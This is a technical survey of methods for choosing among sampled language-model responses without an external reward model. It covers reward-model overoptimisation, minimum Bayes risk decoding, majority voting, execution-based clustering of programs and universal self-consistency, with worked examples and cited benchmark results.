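# Choosing Among Sampled Responses Without an External Reward Model

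## Best-of-n sampling and the reasons for doing without a reward model

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's output without changing the model. It draws several responses to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to rate responses. Other methods do without the reward model and choose using the original model's own responses and probabilities, such as how many responses reach the same answer or how much probability the model gave to the words in each response.

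A language model can give many responses to one prompt because it generates text partly by chance. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then drawing the next token at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, while at any positive value it may pick a different one, and a single early difference can change the rest of the response. Running the model 64 times on one maths problem at a positive temperature therefore produces 64 texts with different reasoning and often different answers. Each text is a candidate, and a selector is any rule that returns one of the n candidates.

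A reward model is typically a language model with an added output that produces a single number. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and adjust the model until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score. This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. For maths or code, developers can train on labels of "correct" and "incorrect" instead of preferences. Most reward models score the whole response, but a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that the usual practice is then to keep the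 lowest step score, which emphasizes finding errors. Best-of-n could use any score, but the term alone refers to selection with a reward model.

### Why choosing is harder than sampling

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the success rate of oracle selection, a hypothetical method that returns a correct candidate whenever there is one, and no real selector can do better.

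Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.05. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is 40% with ten attempts and 96% with 64, but on average only about three of the 64 are correct. A selector that picks at random is still correct only 5% of the time, however large n is. With 64 attempts, a better selector could raise that to as much as 96%.

The formula holds for one question at a time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that p varies widely across the questions of a benchmark, and that a few very hard ones keep the average success rate down. If one question has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.001, an oracle choosing from ten attempts at each succeeds about 50% of the time on average. Applying the formula to the average p of roughly 0.25 would wrongly predict 94%.

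In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three practical ways to select an answer: a majority vote on the final answer, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote that weighted each sample by its reward score. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting cannot benefit from a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. A reward model could, because it scores each sample separately. This one did not, even though it ranked highly on the reasoning section of a public leaderboard for reward models.

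Those coverage figures count a sample as correct if its final answer matches, so lucky guesses inflate them somewhat. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that over 90% contained valid reasoning, which a good selector could detect. They did not repeat the check on the harder MATH problems. When software can check the candidates, it can pick out a correct one whenever one is sampled. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports that each come with a test suite, 250 attempts per issue raised another model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%.

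### The complaints against reward models

The most obvious reason to avoid a reward model is the money and compute it requires. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often has as many parameters as the model whose output it scores. In their comparison, the process reward model had 7 billion parameters and the generator had 8 billion. Someone has to pay for labels and train the reward model, which then has to read every candidate at run time, so the compute needed for scoring grows with n.

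Reward models can also fail on material unlike their training data. Kang and colleagues used one reward model to choose among 64 candidates per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks. On GSM8K it reached 89.91% accuracy, against 82.08% for taking the first answer. On CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict a Python program's output, it reached only 39.62%, against 42.93% for the first answer. This result is consistent with a failure on unfamiliar material but doesn't prove it, because Kang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and a process reward model built for maths reached 48.61% on the same code benchmark.

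The remaining complaint about reward models is overoptimisation, in which true quality stalls or falls as selection or training pushes harder on an imperfect score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law" as other names for it in work on language models. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The damage comes from errors that lift bad candidates to the top, not from imperfection alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the candidates are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n loses nothing.

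Researchers had often seen reward model overoptimization, but human labels were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then ran best-of-n on the proxy's score and recorded the gold score of each selected response. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

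Their formula for the curve is short. They measured the pressure of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score relative to a single sample is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain, β sets the drag, and both depend on the reward model. The peak lies at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Because d grows very slowly with n (about 1.8 at n = 64, 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000), best-of-n approaches its peak gradually, and a strong reward model may never get there at an affordable n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still held.

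They had two explanations for the curve. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, selecting the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. In the simple cases they analysed, this slows the gain but never reverses it. They attributed the decline to candidates that lie outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and hard selection then returns answers far past the point where length helps. They expected this mechanism to dominate but did not isolate it. β shrank steadily as the proxies grew, which they took to mean that larger reward models are more robust. Because the gold model is a stand-in for human judgement, the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what annotators mark as better and what people want.

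Later work has confirmed the decline by scoring responses against correct answers instead of a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512, and on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard from 17.3% to 1.7%. The height of the peak seems to depend on the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, each further gain of the same size requires a dataset many times larger, so raising the peak brings back the objection about cost.

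These complaints are not decisive, because repairs exist. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates the effect, though it may be too conservative in practice. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on ordinary responses to reproduce the reward model's internal features, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward score to penalize unusual candidates. This raised GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the small network had seen no training examples, accuracy with the repaired score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ranking by the penalty alone gave 22.1%, even though the penalty measures only how unusual a candidate's features are inside the reward model, not how good the response is.

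### Signals that can replace the reward model

Selection without a reward model draws on four sources of information, one of which is agreement between the samples. Wrong answers can differ from each other in many ways, so an answer that many candidates share is more likely than average to be right. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends the idea to free text by returning the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. Universal self-consistency prompts the model to read all the candidates and choose the one most consistent with the rest.

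The model's own token probabilities can help in judging each candidate. At every step, the model computes a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, and a sharply peaked distribution suggests confidence. Self-certainty, a measure that Kang and colleagues based on this hypothesis, averages how far each distribution is from uniform.

In self-evaluation, the model receives a second prompt to judge whether one of its responses is correct or which of several is best. Developers can also train a small classifier, called a hidden-state probe, to predict whether a response is correct from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes.

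Like a reward model, these signals do not measure quality directly, and a signal is not safe to maximise just because it replaces a reward model.

### What counts as external

An external reward model is a separate model that developers trained to tell good responses from bad. A selection method avoids one if it uses no such model when choosing among responses. Most chat models have been trained against a reward model, but what they learned from it is now part of their own weights, so it doesn't count as external. This definition leaves four borderline cases.

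An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Using one as the similarity measure for minimum Bayes risk decoding adds a second trained network and some computation. But the embedding model measures only how similar two responses are and can't measure the quality of a single response, so a selector that uses it does not depend on an external reward model.

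Whether a code interpreter provides outside information about correctness depends on how it is used. Running every candidate program on the same inputs and grouping those with identical outputs measures only agreement among the candidates. Tests written by a person do provide outside information, so they act as an external verifier, though not a trained one. Where such tests exist, there is little need for the methods above, but the results can still be wrong. Brown and colleagues found unreliable test suites in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. In CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had listed correct solutions that failed the tests. Tests that the model writes itself count as its own judgement.

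The hidden-state probe is the hardest method to classify, since it learns from labelled answers as many reward models do. It belongs with the internal methods because it depends on the generating model's activations and adds only a small classifier. It avoids only the compute needed to run a separate reward model. It still needs labels and may still fail on questions unlike those in its training set.

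A judge that is the same model under a different prompt is internal, because it uses the same weights and nobody has trained anything new. A different language model used as the judge, such as a larger one, is external, even if its developers never intended it as a reward model.

| Method | What it needs beyond the samples | Labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | A separate scoring model | Preferences or correctness | One scoring pass per candidate |
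| Majority voting | Final answers that a program can extract and compare | None | Almost none |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | A utility function, sometimes an embedding model | None for the selection itself | A comparison of every pair of candidates |
| Universal self-consistency | A context window that holds all the candidates | None | One further call to the model |
| Self-certainty | The full next-token distribution at every step | None | Almost none |
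| Self-evaluation | A judging prompt | None | One or more further calls |
| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal activations | Correctness | A small classifier |

Access to the model can limit the choice of method as much as computation does. A user whose service returns only text can vote among responses, compare them or ask the model to judge them, but cannot compute self-certainty or run a probe.

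## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and majority voting

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the candidate most similar on average to the others, so its result depends on how similarity is measured. If two responses count as similar only when their final answers match, MBR decoding becomes majority voting, and if they must match word for word, it returns the single most probable response.

### The rule and its estimate

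Let x be the prompt and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to response y. A utility function u(h, y) is a number that expresses how good response h would be if y were the ideal response. MBR decoding looks for

h* = argmax_h E[u(h, y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

where E is the average over all possible responses y, weighted by their probability, and argmax_h picks the h that makes this average largest. The name comes from decision theory, which calls the expected loss of a choice its risk. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so the choice with the highest expected utility also has the lowest risk.

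Ideally, y would range over the responses that competent people would give. Nobody can sample those for a new prompt, so the rule uses the model's own distribution instead, as Jinnai and Ariu (2024) state explicitly in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. The rule can therefore work when the model's most probable response is bad, as long as the model's responses as a whole are roughly right.

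Nobody can compute the formula exactly either, because there are infinitely many possible responses. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, approximated it with n samples y₁, …, yₙ:

h* = argmax over h in {y₁, …, yₙ} of (1/n) · [u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, yₙ)]

Each sample serves as both a candidate and a reference (a stand-in for the ideal response). A response that the model gives often will appear several times among the samples and carry more weight, so the method doesn't need access to any probabilities.

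Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares every candidate with every sample, which takes n² comparisons when the n samples also serve as the candidates. For n = 64, that is 4,096. Skipping the comparison of each candidate with itself leaves 4,032, and a symmetric utility function halves that to 2,016. When the utility function is a neural network, as it often is in translation, the comparisons can take longer than generating the samples.

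### From speech recognition to translation

MBR decoding came to language generation from speech recognition, where the usual rule was to output the most probable sequence of words. That rule minimises the chance of any error in the sentence, but developers judge recognisers by the number of wrong words. Xu, Povey and colleagues (2010) give a small example of the difference in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination Based on a Recursion*. Suppose a recogniser assigns the sentence A B C a probability of 0.4, and A D X and A D Y 0.3 each. A B C is the most probable sentence, but there is a 0.6 probability that one of the others is correct and two words are wrong, so its expected number of errors is 1.2. For A D X, the expected number is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The best output is A D C, which differs from each of the three by exactly one word and so has an expected error of 1.0,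 even though the recogniser assigns it no probability. A method that only selects among the recogniser's sentences cannot output A D C, so its best choice is A D X or A D Y.

Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that minimum Bayes risk decoding improved speech recognition over choosing the most probable sequence. The gain was not dependable, however. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, note that a recogniser designed to minimise word errors often makes the same decisions as one that picks the most probable sentence.

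Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the method to translation. Their system listed the 1,000 most likely English translations of each Chinese sentence and returned the one closest on average to the whole list, with each translation weighted by its probability. They wanted to tune a system to whichever metric would be used to evaluate it, without retraining. They also showed that the conventional rule of choosing the most probable string is a special case of MBR decoding. It results from a loss of 0 for a translation identical to the reference and 1 for anything else, which penalizes one slightly awkward word as heavily as nonsense.

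### Why the most probable response can be a poor one

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding a token cannot raise it. A long, good answer also shares probability with many equally good paraphrases, while a short, odd response does not.

Eikema and Aziz measured how widely translation models spread their probability across possible translations. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. The samples accounted for less than 1% of the total probability in the Sinhala and Nepali tests, and for 6.9% to 9.1% in the German tests. All 1,000 samples were different for 41.5% to 87.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. In the Sinhala and Nepali tests, the output of beam search, the standard method for finding a highly probable translation, appeared among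 the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences.

Earlier research had found that the most probable translation is often the empty string. In Eikema and Aziz's samples, the empty string appeared about once in 1,000 draws for the sentences where it appeared at all. Choosing the most frequent string would not always exclude it, since the other 999 strings may also occur once each. Choosing the string with the highest average similarity to the others does exclude it under most utility functions, because an empty string resembles none of them.

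They then tried MBR decoding with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility function. METEOR is a metric based on the words a translation shares with a reference. Averaged over all the test sets, a single sample scored 22.4, beam search 28.6 and MBR decoding 28.8. Oracle selection from the same 30 samples would have scored 32.0. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search for Sinhala and Nepali (26.0 to 24.3) but lower for German (34.4 to 37.1). The comparison probably favors MBR decoding slightly, because METEOR was also the evaluation metric.

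Those were translation-only models, and the advantage is smaller in a recent test of general language models. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) tested four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on Finnish-to-English translation, drawing 20 samples per sentence. MBR decoding and beam search had the same score to three decimal places on all four. The utility function was the similarity of text embeddings, while the score came from COMET, a trained translation metric, so MBR decoding was not scored by the measure it optimized.

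A typical response is not necessarily a probable one. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions from a 7-billion-parameter model. A response's average similarity to the others fell steadily with its distance from the centre of the sample (the correlation was −0.85 when they measured distance in ten dimensions), but it was only weakly related to the response's log probability. MBR decoding returns the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the rest.

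### A worked example, and the role of the utility function

Suppose someone asks when the ferry leaves, and four samples give these responses:

- A: The ferry leaves around eight
- B: The ferry leaves at nine
- C: The ferry departs at seven
- D: The boat leaves at seven

Suppose also that the model gives A a probability of 3% and each of the others 2%, so A is the most probable response. Each response is five words long, and the utility is the number of words that two responses share, divided by five.

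| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The diagonal adds the same amount to every average, so it does not affect the ranking. The most probable response ranks last. MBR decoding returns B because B shares three words with each of the other responses.

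Now let the utility be 1 if two responses name the same time and 0 if they do not.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

C and D tie for first place, and both give seven as the answer. The model and the four responses are the same as before, but the selected answer changes from nine to seven because word overlap gives "nine" no more weight than "at".

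Kumar and Byrne describe a real case of this kind. Two English translations of a Chinese news sentence had identical scores on three metrics that compare words, including BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. One translation was a complete sentence in which Guangdong "exported" goods, while the other had no verb. A loss function that compared the translations' grammatical structure gave them error rates of 65.4% and 92.3%, respectively.

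The utility function also determines which response is chosen when the samples fall into separate groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates this with numbers in place of texts. If the samples form two humps along a line and the utility is the negative squared distance, the best point is the overall mean, which lies between the humps, where there are hardly any samples. If the utility counts only close neighbours, the best point is the peak of the larger hump.

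Text can show the same effect. In one example from Eikema and colleagues, a prompt tells the model to choose between writing troubleshooting steps for a router and writing an email requesting a replacement. MBR decoding with BLEURT, a trained measure of sentence similarity, returned a response that mixed the two. To see how common this is, they built 3,000 sets of responses with known groups, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. They checked whether the response that MBR decoding chose from a whole set was also the one it would have chosen from that response's group alone. The two choices matched in 48.3% of cases with BLEURT and 36.3% with BERTScore, another similarity measure. A compromise between groups can be right when the uncertainty is real ("it is either A or B"), but it does more harm on open-ended chat prompts, which allow many forms of good response.

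Because the choice depends heavily on the measure, Xu and colleagues warn against tuning a system too closely to a metric that is only a proxy for what the user needs.

### Majority voting as a special case

The second table of the ferry example was already a vote. To state it in general, let g(y) be the final answer that a program extracts from response y, such as the number at the end of a maths solution. Define the utility as

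u(h, y) = 1 if g(h) = g(y), and 0 otherwise

The average utility of candidate h is then the fraction of the n samples that have the same final answer as h. Maximising it means returning a response with the most frequent answer, which is majority voting. A program can extract the n answers and count them without comparing pairs. It must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, so *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) compares answers in a normalised form, such as a symbolic expression.

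The result depends on the extraction step. Exact match on the whole text selects the most probable string, with all its faults, while exact match on the extracted answer adds up the probability of every response that ends in that answer, whatever comes before it. In the ferry example, A is the most probable sentence at 3%, but the two sentences that give the answer as seven have a combined probability of 4%.

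Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for language models under the name self-consistency. They applied it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Models usually took the most likely token at every step, which gives one line of reasoning and one answer. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many lines of reasoning, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common answer. A hard problem often has several valid solutions, and the vote pools them because they all reach the same answer. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues point out that the "consensus" scores developers published for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can be read as the same calculation, but they add a reward score to the utility in their own method, so it needs an external model.

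When the model answers without much reasoning, voting may add nothing. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, Tomov and colleagues found that a vote over 20 samples gave the wrong answer 63.2% of the time with the smallest Gemma model, compared with 62.7% for beam search. With the other three models, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, in either direction. A short answer has few possible wordings, so the most probable string usually contains the most probable answer.

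### Voting on what programs do

Two correct programs for the same task can have almost no text in common, and a program has no final answer to extract. Programs can instead be compared by running them. Execution-based voting clusters programs that give identical outputs on the same inputs and returns a member of the largest cluster. In the MBR formula, the utility is 1 if two programs give the same output on all of these inputs and 0 otherwise.

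Shi and colleagues (2022) proposed this form of MBR decoding for code generation. Their method requires a few inputs for each task but not the correct outputs.

The inputs must be varied enough to tell the programs apart. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. One candidate sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, while another removes duplicates first. Both return 2 on the list 3, 1, 2, but on 5, 5, 4 the first returns 5 and the second correctly returns 4. If no input repeats its largest number, the two programs fall into the same cluster and the vote cannot favour either. Programs that crash also need a separate rule, because otherwise a large group that fails on every input could form the winning cluster.

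AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, used clustering on a larger scale. It generated a very large number of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the remaining programs on inputs that another model had written, grouped them by output and submitted one program from each of the largest clusters. The contests allowed several submissions, so the correct program did not need to be in the largest cluster. Only the clustering step relies on agreement among samples, because the example tests are an external verifier.

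### When the vote finds the correct answer

As the number of samples n grows, each answer's share of them approaches its probability under the model, so the vote converges to the most probable answer. Voting therefore helps on a question if the correct answer is the most probable one, even if its probability is below one half.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability 40% and four different wrong answers with 15% each. Any single response is more likely wrong than right. In a vote, however, the correct answer competes with each wrong answer separately, and it leads every one of them by 25 points. With independent samples and ties broken at random, the vote returns the correct answer

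- 40% of the time with one sample
- 55% with five
- 69% with ten
- about 95% with 40
- about 99% with 64.

If the model gave one of the wrong answers with probability 45% instead, majority voting would select that answer just as reliably, and drawing more samples would lower the accuracy.

The share of votes the correct answer needs to win depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the errors fall on a single alternative, so the correct answer needs more than half. With four options, it can lead with any share above 25% if the errors are evenly spread. A numerical question can have thousands of wrong answers, so the correct one may lead with a small share.

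The number of samples majority voting needs depends on the gap between the two most common answers. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the closest rival 35% of the time, distinguishing them takes nearly 40 times as many samples as it would if the rival appeared 15% of the time, for the same reliability. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues list the many samples often needed for a good gain as the main disadvantage of majority voting.

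Majority voting also gives a lower bound on the share of samples that are wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable risk under the model's distribution is never greater than the risk of the true answer. In majority voting, if the leading answer has 40% of the samples, no other answer has more, so at least 60% of the samples are wrong whichever answer is correct. A low share for the leading answer therefore proves that many samples are wrong, but a high share doesn't prove that most are right, since the samples may agree on a mistake.

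### Answers with structure

Many answers have internal structure, such as a list of items or the set of facts in a summary. Majority voting treats two lists that differ by one item as entirely different answers, and text similarity gives weight to irrelevant wording. Tomov and colleagues convert each response to the structure the task calls for, sometimes using another language model, and then compute the best answer within that structure.

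For sets, they use the Hamming distance, which counts the items that appear in one set but not in the other. The best answer under this distance contains every item that at least half of the samples contain. Suppose three samples list the oceans bordering the United States as {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}. Each ocean appears in two of the three, so the combined answer is all three oceans, which is correct even though no sample gave it. Its average distance to the samples is 1, while each sample's own average is 4/3. If each sample had named a single, different ocean, the combined answer would have been the empty set, in effect a refusal to answer. Like the sentence A D C in the speech example, these combined answers are syntheses, so the method no longer strictly selects among the samples.

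On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, the combined set was closer to the correct set than the best single sample under the same distance. The average Hamming distance fell from 0.838 to 0.729 with the smaller Gemma model and from 0.551 to 0.525 with the largest Qwen model. F1, a score that balances missing items against wrong ones, improved much less, from 0.570 to 0.576 and from 0.695 to 0.698 respectively. The method helps most when the samples disagree, because there is little to combine when they are all alike. For questions with a single answer, it reduces to majority voting.

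### Reducing the number of comparisons

Combining sets in this way takes one pass over the n samples, since it only counts how often each item appears. Combining embeddings under cosine similarity also takes one pass, since the best point is the average of all the embeddings, rescaled to length one. For other utility functions, researchers have looked for ways to avoid most of the n² comparisons, and Jinnai and Ariu describe several that were available by 2024.

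The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to keep all the candidates but compare them with fewer references. With 64 candidates and 16 references, the number falls from 4,096 to 1,024. Coarse-to-fine selection uses a fast measure, such as word overlap, to shorten the list, then applies the slower one to the remaining candidates. Reference aggregation averages the internal representations of all the references and compares each candidate once with the average, so n candidates need only n comparisons. It does not work with metrics that process the two texts token by token. Confidence-based pruning compares the candidates with a few references at a time and drops those that are unlikely to overtake the current leader, but developers have to tune its settings on separate data for each speed they want.

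Jinnai and Ariu removed the tuning with a method that halves the list of candidates in each round and accepts a fixed budget of comparisons. With 64 candidates and a budget of 1,008, a quarter of the full number, it works as follows:

| Round | Candidates left | References per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 4 | 42 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 |

The method drops weak candidates after a handful of comparisons and compares only the last two with every sample. It reuses earlier comparisons from round to round, so it stays well within its budget. In tests on translation, summarisation and image captioning, it ran roughly four to eight times faster than full MBR decoding with a marginal loss of quality. It also matched confidence-based pruning, even though Jinnai and Ariu gave pruning the best settings for each budget, chosen on the test data. The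 mathematical guarantee applies to a variant that discards its earlier comparisons after each round. Jinnai and Ariu expect the version they tested to do at least as well, but have not proved it.

These savings apply only to the comparisons. The model still has to generate all n responses, which takes nearly all the computation in majority voting on long reasoning texts.

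## Measuring agreement between free-form responses

Majority voting needs answers that a program can recognise as the same. If a model summarises the same news story 64 times, it will usually write 64 different texts. Each text then gets one vote, so voting does no better than a random pick. Extracting a final answer doesn't help, because a summary has none. Even a factual question can cause this problem. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, give the example of asking where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One response names Japan, China and the United Kingdom, another names Japan, China and India, and a third names Japan, China, India and Saudi Arabia. No two lists are identical, though all three include Japan and China.

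Free-form responses need a looser test of sameness, which either the model itself or a program can apply.

### Universal self-consistency

Universal self-consistency (USC) uses the model that wrote the responses to compare them. A program numbers the candidates, puts them in a new prompt with the question, and asks the model for "the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The prompt also specifies the words the reply must begin with, so the program can extract the chosen response's number.

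The prompt does not define consistency, so the model can compare final numbers in a maths problem and individual countries in the coffee question, where it picked the response whose countries appeared most often across the candidates.

Language models are unreliable judges of whether a solution is correct, but Chen and colleagues argue that consistency is easier to judge. A model more or less has to be able to solve a problem to check a solution, but it only has to read and count to see that five of eight solutions reach the answer 32.

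They tested this with Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, drawing eight samples per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BIRD-SQL asks for database queries and ARCADE for Python code in data-science notebooks. For both, "voting" means running the programs and comparing their outputs. TruthfulQA has 817 questions written to elicit common falsehoods, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 model rated whether each answer was truthful.

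| Task (model) | Greedy decoding | Random candidate | Voting | USC | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (PaLM 2-L) | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH (PaLM 2-L) | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 26.0 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA (PaLM 2-L) | 62.1 | 62.9 | not applicable | 67.7 | 93.8 |

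USC scored within half a point of voting wherever voting was possible, including on code, where USC did not run any programs. On TruthfulQA it gained 5.6 points over greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at every step. With gpt-3.5-turbo the gain was smaller, from 79.8% to 82.5%. USC still scored well below oracle selection, especially on TruthfulQA and MATH.

Earlier work had shown that models judging several texts can favour certain positions in the list. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffled the candidates five times, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3. This rules out a selector that chooses by position alone, which would have scored about 83%. It doesn't rule out a partial preference, because shuffling spreads the good candidates evenly over the positions, so average accuracy would stay steady even if the model often chose the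 first response for being first. Counting how often each position wins is a better test. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) includes such a count for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the distribution suggests position bias.

### Many candidates and newer models

USC's accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from eight to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggles with long prompts and counts imperfectly. USC's choices also matched those of voting less often at 16 samples. The gains from adding samples stopped after five on SummScreen, a set of TV transcripts to summarise, but continued on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL. Chen and colleagues recommended about eight samples.

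Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) ran USC with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on up to 256 candidates. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems with unit tests, and CNN/DailyMail is a set of news stories to summarise. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A dash means the candidates no longer fitted into the model's context window.

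| Task (model) | n = 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, % correct (Llama) | 66.0 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| HumanEval, % correct (Qwen) | 83.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | – |
| MATH, % correct (Llama) | 52.8 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| MATH, % correct (Qwen) | 84.5 | 88.3 | 88.3 | – | – | – | – |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 (Llama) | 29.2 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.3 |

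Accuracy on code peaked at 8 or 16 candidates and then fell slightly. On the summaries, USC did worse than choosing at random for every number of candidates. On MATH, with 16 candidates from Llama, USC reached 60.0%, compared with 67.3% for voting.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) helps to explain the gap. Oh and Lee drew ten responses per question and checked how often each selector's choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing responses. Chen and colleagues had used a similar figure to argue that consistency is easy to judge, since USC matched the vote more often than either method was correct. But a random pick also lands in the largest group most of the time, because that group is large. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, USC landed there only slightly more often than a random pick, on 86.2%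 of GSM8K questions compared with 83.7%. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the figures were 79.1% for USC and 74.9% for a random pick.

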